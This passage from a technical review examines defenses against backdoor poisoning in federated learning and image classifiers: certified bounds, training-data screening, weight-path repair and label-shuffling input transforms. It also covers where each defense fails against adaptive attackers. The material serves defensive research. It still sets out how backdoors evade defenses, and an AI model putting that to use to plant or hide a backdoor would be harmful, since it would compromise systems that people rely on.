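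In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) tested CRFL against a newer attack on the harder image collections CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They found that adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced CRFL's accuracy on the main task by nearly half. Chen here is Jinghui Chen of Pennsylvania State University, so the test is independent of the CRFL team. The test used deep networks, for which CRFL is a practical defense but has no valid certificate.

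### Voting among separately trained models

Cao and colleagues published a different certificate a few months before CRFL. They train many models, each on a random group of clients, and take a majority vote among them. A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose groups it belongs to. The proof assumes the worst, that every such model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. With n clients, m of them malicious, and k clients per group, the winner stays the same if

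p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 · C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where p_y and p_z are the vote shares of the top two classes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. The fraction on the right is the share of groups without a malicious client.

In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiment, 20 of 1,000 clients were malicious and each group had 10 clients. About 18% of groups would contain at least one malicious client, so the winning label must lead by about 37 percentage points. With 500 models, they certified 88% of test images as correctly classified. They also proved that the number of malicious clients their method can certify against cannot be raised without assumptions about how the models are trained.

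This is a much stronger guarantee than CRFL's. It holds for any trigger, any change of labels and any enlargement of updates, in every round, and it works for deep networks. The main drawback is that it requires training 500 models, whereas CRFL trains one and makes noisy copies of it, which takes little computation. Each model also learns from only 1% of the clients, which in this experiment means 600 images. That is enough to recognise most handwritten digits but would be a serious handicap on harder tasks. Fang and Chen left the method out of their tests because training hundreds of models was impractical.

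In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation by dividing the clients into groups and training one model per group. If each client belongs to only one group, a malicious client can change at most one model's vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. For example, a 16–4 vote among 20 groups can withstand at least five malicious clients.

Random groups work less well when clients have very different data, since a group may contain few examples of some classes. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes clients with different data in each group. The server estimates what kind of data each client has from an initial update. In image experiments, this tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

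However, the grouping may weaken the proof. *FLCert* can use a fixed rule to assign each client to a group by its identity alone. In *CARVY-FL*, the groups depend on updates that malicious clients can falsify, so one false update could move honest clients between groups and alter several models. The calculation still assumes that each malicious client affects only one group. Nakada and colleagues say that their tests with real attacks partially address the effects of which groups attackers end up in, but such tests can't prove that the assumption holds in the worst case.

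### Privacy and hardened clients

Chen's later work on federated learning includes a certificate based on differential privacy. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) starts from training methods that hide whether any one client took part. Under these methods, changing one client's data can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. This bound also limits what a malicious client can achieve, whatever attack it uses.

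The server clips each client's update separately before adding noise to the total. An attacker therefore gains little by enlarging an update, and the server does not need to know the enlargement factor, as it does in CRFL. The proof doesn't need a convex loss either. If F_A and F_B are the average confidences in the top two classes over many training runs, the prediction is safe from fewer than K malicious clients, where

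K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

More privacy doesn't always increase K, because the noise that reduces ε also lowers the model's confidence in its answers. In an experiment where 200 clients trained a model to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, the best ε was about 0.63. The model's accuracy on clean images was 97%, and the strongest certificate for any test image covered about four malicious clients. Many images had weaker certificates. With this ε and the paper's δ of 0.0029, even complete confidence in the right answer would give K = 4.5.

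Four of 200 clients is 2%, the same proportion for which Cao and colleagues certified 88% accuracy on all ten digits. The privacy method looks weaker in this comparison, and it also took a lot of computation, because Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate the confidences. As they point out, each extra model also weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the standard rule for adding up privacy losses, 1,000 models with an ε of 0.63 each have a combined ε of 630, which gives no meaningful protection. The experiment therefore supports the link between privacy and robustness but doesn't achieve both at once.

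They also prove a lower bound on the attacker's expected loss, which measures how far the poisoned model falls short of what the attacker wants. This bound does always improve with more privacy. It limits an attack's average success but does not guarantee any particular prediction.

*FLIP*, presented at ICLR in 2023 with Kaiyuan Zhang as first author and Chen as a co-author, gives honest clients a larger role in the defense. They search for patterns that could act as triggers, as a detector does, and train their models to resist them, so that the updates they send counteract the backdoor in the shared model. The paper's theory relates training loss to the attack success rate and to accuracy on clean data, whereas CRFL certifies individual predictions. In practice, the defense depends on honest clients finding patterns similar enough to the real trigger and taking part often enough to counter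 the attackers.

### A certificate that includes labels

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) deals explicitly with the changed labels that CRFL's calculation leaves out. The framework sets separate limits on how many training samples an attacker changes and on how much it changes each input, each label, and the test input. The defender trains models on random subsets of the data, with noise added to the inputs and labels, and combines their predictions by vote.

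Like CRFL's proof, this one bounds a divergence between what the defender would get from clean data and from poisoned data, then shows that the vote cannot change. It allows a family of divergences, including CRFL's, and doesn't depend on how the models are trained, so it doesn't require convexity.

This framework is designed for a defender who holds the whole dataset. A federated server can't add noise to data it never receives, and malicious clients could refuse if the server asked them to add it.

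## Finding poisoned training data and disabling a backdoor

A detector such as Wang and colleagues' tests whether a model as a whole has a backdoor. It doesn't identify which training samples planted the backdoor or show how to make the model safe to use. A developer who has the full training set can look for the poisoned samples, delete them and train again. This also requires enough computing power to retrain the network and some images known to be clean.

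Someone who only downloaded the finished model can't search its training data for poisoned examples, but can try to repair the model with some clean images. If the repair does little harm to clean networks, a developer could apply it to every downloaded model without first determining whether it has a backdoor.

### Screening samples with dropout

In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a network on the suspect data, then use dropout to switch off randomly chosen neurons and check which of its answers change. Developers normally use dropout during training, but PSBD applies it afterwards. With those neurons off, the network loses many of the features it used to recognize a clean picture of a cat, and it often changes its answer. It usually still gives the target label to a picture with the trigger, because it has learned the link between the two so firmly that the remaining neurons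 are enough.

Li and colleagues first tried measuring how much the network's confidence varied from one dropout run to the next. That worked for a simple patch but not for the image-warping attack WaNet. They then compared the confidence with and without dropout:

score(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) · Σ P_c(x, dropout run i)

Here c is the class that the full network predicts, P_c is its confidence in that class, and k is the number of dropout runs, three in their pilot experiments. A low score suggests that an image may be poisoned. Suppose the network is 95% confident that a photograph shows a cat, and its confidence in "cat" drops to 10%, 30% and 5% in three runs. The average is 15%, so the score is 0.80. If its confidence in the target label for a stamped photograph goes from 99% to 97%, 98% and 96%, the score is only 0.02.

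Too little dropout leaves predictions for clean images unchanged, while too much also changes those for poisoned images. The defender chooses the share of neurons to switch off using a small set of clean images, which need no labels. At a suitable rate, predictions change for about 80% of these images, and the gap between that share and the share for the training set is as large as possible. This gap suggests that the training set contains images whose predictions resist dropout. PSBD then flags every training image that scores below the 25th percentile of the clean images' scores.

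Li and colleagues tested seven attacks, including blended pictures, noise computed for each image and a clean-label attack, on three image datasets. The poisoning ratio was 10%, except for the Adaptive-Blend attack, where it was 1% or 2%.

| Images | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Lowest share caught for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% | 98.2% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 95.5% | 19.2% | 89.9% |
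| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% | 83.9% |

Lowering the 10% ratio to 5% changed these averages by at most about two percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, the next-best method caught 73% of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, however, an older method called SCAN caught at least 89% of poisoned images in six of the seven attacks, while flagging no more than 3.4% of clean ones. It caught none in the Adaptive-Blend attack, which adds correctly labeled pictures that carry the trigger, making the poisoned images harder to tell apart from clean ones. SCAN was also too slow for the other two collections.

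PSBD's main drawback is that it discards clean data. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 poisoned images, it would on average catch about 4,970 of them and throw out about 6,100 clean ones. Against Adaptive-Blend, with 500 poisoned images, it would catch 491 and throw out about 9,100 clean ones. Losses like these are almost inevitable because the threshold is defined so that a quarter of the clean collection falls below it. For the same reason, PSBD would flag images in an unpoisoned training set, so it can't show whether an attack took place.

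The clean images lost may also come mostly from the target class. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that when dropout changed the prediction for a clean image, the new prediction was nearly always the target label. Clean images already in the target class should therefore tend to keep their label and get low scores, so deleting every flagged image could remove much of that class.

PSBD also misses some poisoned images. It caught 88.6% of those in Tiny ImageNet when the attack computed separate noise for each image. About 1.6% of the training set left after the deletions would still be poisoned, and Wang and colleagues' backdoors usually worked even at 1%, though with different attacks and images. Li and colleagues don't report retraining a network on the screened data, so their results don't show whether screening prevents the backdoor.

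The PSBD paper tests an attacker who knows about the method and adds a penalty during training to give clean images low scores too. PSBD still caught at least 96.7% of poisoned images, after automatically choosing a higher dropout rate. But this attacker controls the training, whereas PSBD is meant for a defender who trains the network on data that an attacker may have altered. A more relevant test would use poisoned images designed to lose their label under dropout.

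### A path between two suspect networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, repair a network by changing its weights. They build on an earlier discovery that a curve through the space of possible weights can connect two separately trained networks of the same design, with every network along the curve about as accurate as the two at the ends.

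The defender starts with two networks, w₁ and w₂, either or both of which may have a backdoor. The curve between them is

φ(t) = (1 − t)² · w₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ + t² · w₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. The defender trains only θ, by repeatedly picking a random point on the curve and reducing that network's errors on clean, labelled images. The repaired network is a point near one end. At t = 0.1, it consists of 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂. A defender with only one suspect network can fine-tune a copy of it on the clean images and use that as the second.

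The networks at the two ends keep their backdoors, but training θ on clean images does nothing to preserve the response to the trigger. In the experiments, a small contribution from θ was enough to disrupt that response.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Before the repair, the two CIFAR-10 networks were 85% and 87% accurate, with attack success rates of 99.9% and 98%. The two SVHN networks were 95% and 92% accurate, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. Each cell below gives accuracy, then attack success rate, after either the repair or, for comparison, ordinary fine-tuning.

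| Clean images | Path, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | Path, SVHN | Fine-tuning, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% | 96% / 2.5% | 96% / 14% |
| 1,000 | 83% / 0.8% | 82% / 0.9% | 94% / 3% | 94% / 7% |
| 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 74% / 1.9% | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% |
| 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 82% / 16% | 76% / 60% |

With 2,500 clean images, the repair removed nearly all of the backdoor without lowering accuracy. With 50, it made the CIFAR-10 network safe from the backdoor but left its accuracy too low for the network to be of much use. Fine-tuning removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor just as well, so the strongest evidence for the path method comes from SVHN, where fine-tuning often failed.

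Zhao and colleagues also connected two untampered CIFAR-10 networks, which shows how much accuracy a developer could lose by applying the repair without first checking for a backdoor. Accuracy along the path fell by at most 5% with 2,500 clean images and at most 10% with 1,000, with the largest losses near the middle. A loss of up to 5% is tolerable for a developer who has a few thousand labelled images.

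The defender still has to choose a point on the curve. Zhao and colleagues used t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 for SVHN. They could measure the attack success rate at each point, but a real defender can't do that without the trigger. This may not matter much, since they found that most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 resisted the backdoor. The repair also worked against an attacker who trained an entire path of backdoored networks and released the two at its ends. However, the main tests used a fixed pattern in the corner of the image, so they provide little evidence that the repair works against warped images or triggers that vary from one image to the next.

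### Changing what the labels mean

*REFINE* (2025) changes a suspect network's inputs and outputs but leaves its weights alone. Yukun Chen of Zhejiang University, the first author, designed it with Shao, Pin-Yu Chen and other colleagues to avoid two weaknesses of earlier defenses that clean up inputs.

Some earlier defenses alter every image to try to break the trigger. Shrinking and padding CIFAR-10 images, for example, cut the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 13%, but it also lowered accuracy from 91% to 85% and had no effect on an attack that uses rotation as the trigger. Other defenses try to reconstruct the trigger and remove it. One of these reduced the patch attack's success rate to 6%, but an attack that blends a faint picture over the whole image still succeeded 62% of the time.

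REFINE first shuffles the labels at random so that none keeps its original meaning. For example, the network's answer "yield" might now stand for "stop". The defender then trains a second network, a U-Net, to turn each image into another of the same size. In this example, the U-Net has to turn stop signs into images that the suspect network classifies as "yield", which REFINE translates back to "stop". Because the U-Net doesn't have to preserve what made the image look like a stop sign, it can change the image drastically and, ideally, destroy the trigger.

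The defender needs clean images from the same source as the original training data. These images can be unlabeled because the suspect network supplies the labels. The training rewards correct answers, and it also pulls converted images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

Yukun Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet:

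| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91–94% | 90–91% | 96–100% | 0.8–1.7% |
| ImageNet subset | 65–72% | 66–67% | 81–100% | 0–2.7% |

The REFINE paper reports that accuracy on ImageNet improved, but its results show that accuracy fell for four of the seven attacks, by as much as 4.5 percentage points. REFINE reduced attack success more consistently than any of the six defenses it was compared with.

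However, these low success rates are less conclusive than they look, because shuffling the labels can lower them even when the trigger still works. Suppose a trigger on a stop sign survives the U-Net and the suspect network still outputs the target label, "speed limit". REFINE maps that output to some other label, so the attack counts as a failure even though the stop sign is still mislabeled. Preventing the attacker from choosing the label gives some protection, but much less than restoring the correct label would.

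When Yukun Chen and colleagues left out the shuffle, six of the seven attacks still succeeded between 63% and 99.5% of the time. They conclude that the shuffle lets the U-Net change images enough to break the trigger. But the result would look much the same if the triggers survived and the shuffle only redirected them. The share of triggered images that receive their correct label would distinguish between these explanations.

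Their theorem sets an upper limit on how much the network's output can change for a given change in its internal features. Raising that limit allows a larger change but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem doesn't settle the question either.

An attacker who knows about REFINE doesn't know which shuffle the defender will pick, and with ten classes there are more than 1.3 million possible shuffles. Yukun Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who prepares the network using a guessed shuffle and their own U-Net. The attack success rate after REFINE was still about 1%, and the preparation lowered the network's accuracy by at least seven points, which might make a customer suspicious. But this attacker mainly tried to make REFINE's training objective easy to satisfy, and training a trigger to survive many different U-Nets would be a more direct attack.

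REFINE disables a backdoor without removing it. Anyone who runs the original network without the U-Net and the label translation is exposed again.

### Vision-language and diffusion models

Most of these methods rely on a fixed list of classes. PSBD needs a predicted class, and REFINE needs labels to shuffle. Diffusion models produce images rather than classes, so the backdoors that Chou, Chen and Ho planted in them in 2023 require other defenses. *Elijah*, which Chou, Chen, Ho and others presented at AAAI in 2024, is designed to eliminate these backdoors using distribution shift, a change in the statistical pattern of the data a model handles.

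Chen also co-wrote *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2025), whose first author is Sahil Verma. Vision-language models work with both pictures and text, and the pre-training objective is the task a developer first trains them on. A repair that works on one downloaded model may therefore fail on another that was first trained on a different task.

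### Do the results carry over to other settings?

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive check on such defenses, reviewing 183 papers on backdoor defenses, including PSBD, REFINE and *Elijah*. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the thousand-class ImageNet-1K. The introduction says researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them, but the review's own count is 58%.

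Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 16 defenses, using three image datasets, four network architectures and five attacks, and found that a defense's success in one setting poorly predicted its success in another. None of the 16 defenses was Chen's, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about PSBD, REFINE or the path repair.

A repair called NAD was among the best on CIFAR-100, but it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. Harder images don't always make a defense worse, though. Metasift, which picks out clean training data, reached at most 13% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 2%.

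Some defenses also greatly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, so applying them to every downloaded model would be unsafe. With I-BAU, average accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data was about 40%, compared with 72% to 91% for undefended networks.

Abad and colleagues ran every defense with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. But a developer who doesn't know the attack may have little basis for choosing better settings. In PSBD's CIFAR-10 experiments, Li and colleagues trained on randomly altered copies of the images only for Adaptive-Blend, to make that attack succeed often enough. A defender wouldn't know to expect this attack.

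The tests of PSBD and REFINE are fairly broad by the review's standards. Each covers seven attacks, including a clean-label one, as well as an attacker who knows the defense. But both rely mainly on one network design, ResNet-18, and neither paper's main experiments include the ImageNet-1K dataset. In the review's experiments on that dataset, only Metasift stopped the attacks without ruining the network's accuracy.
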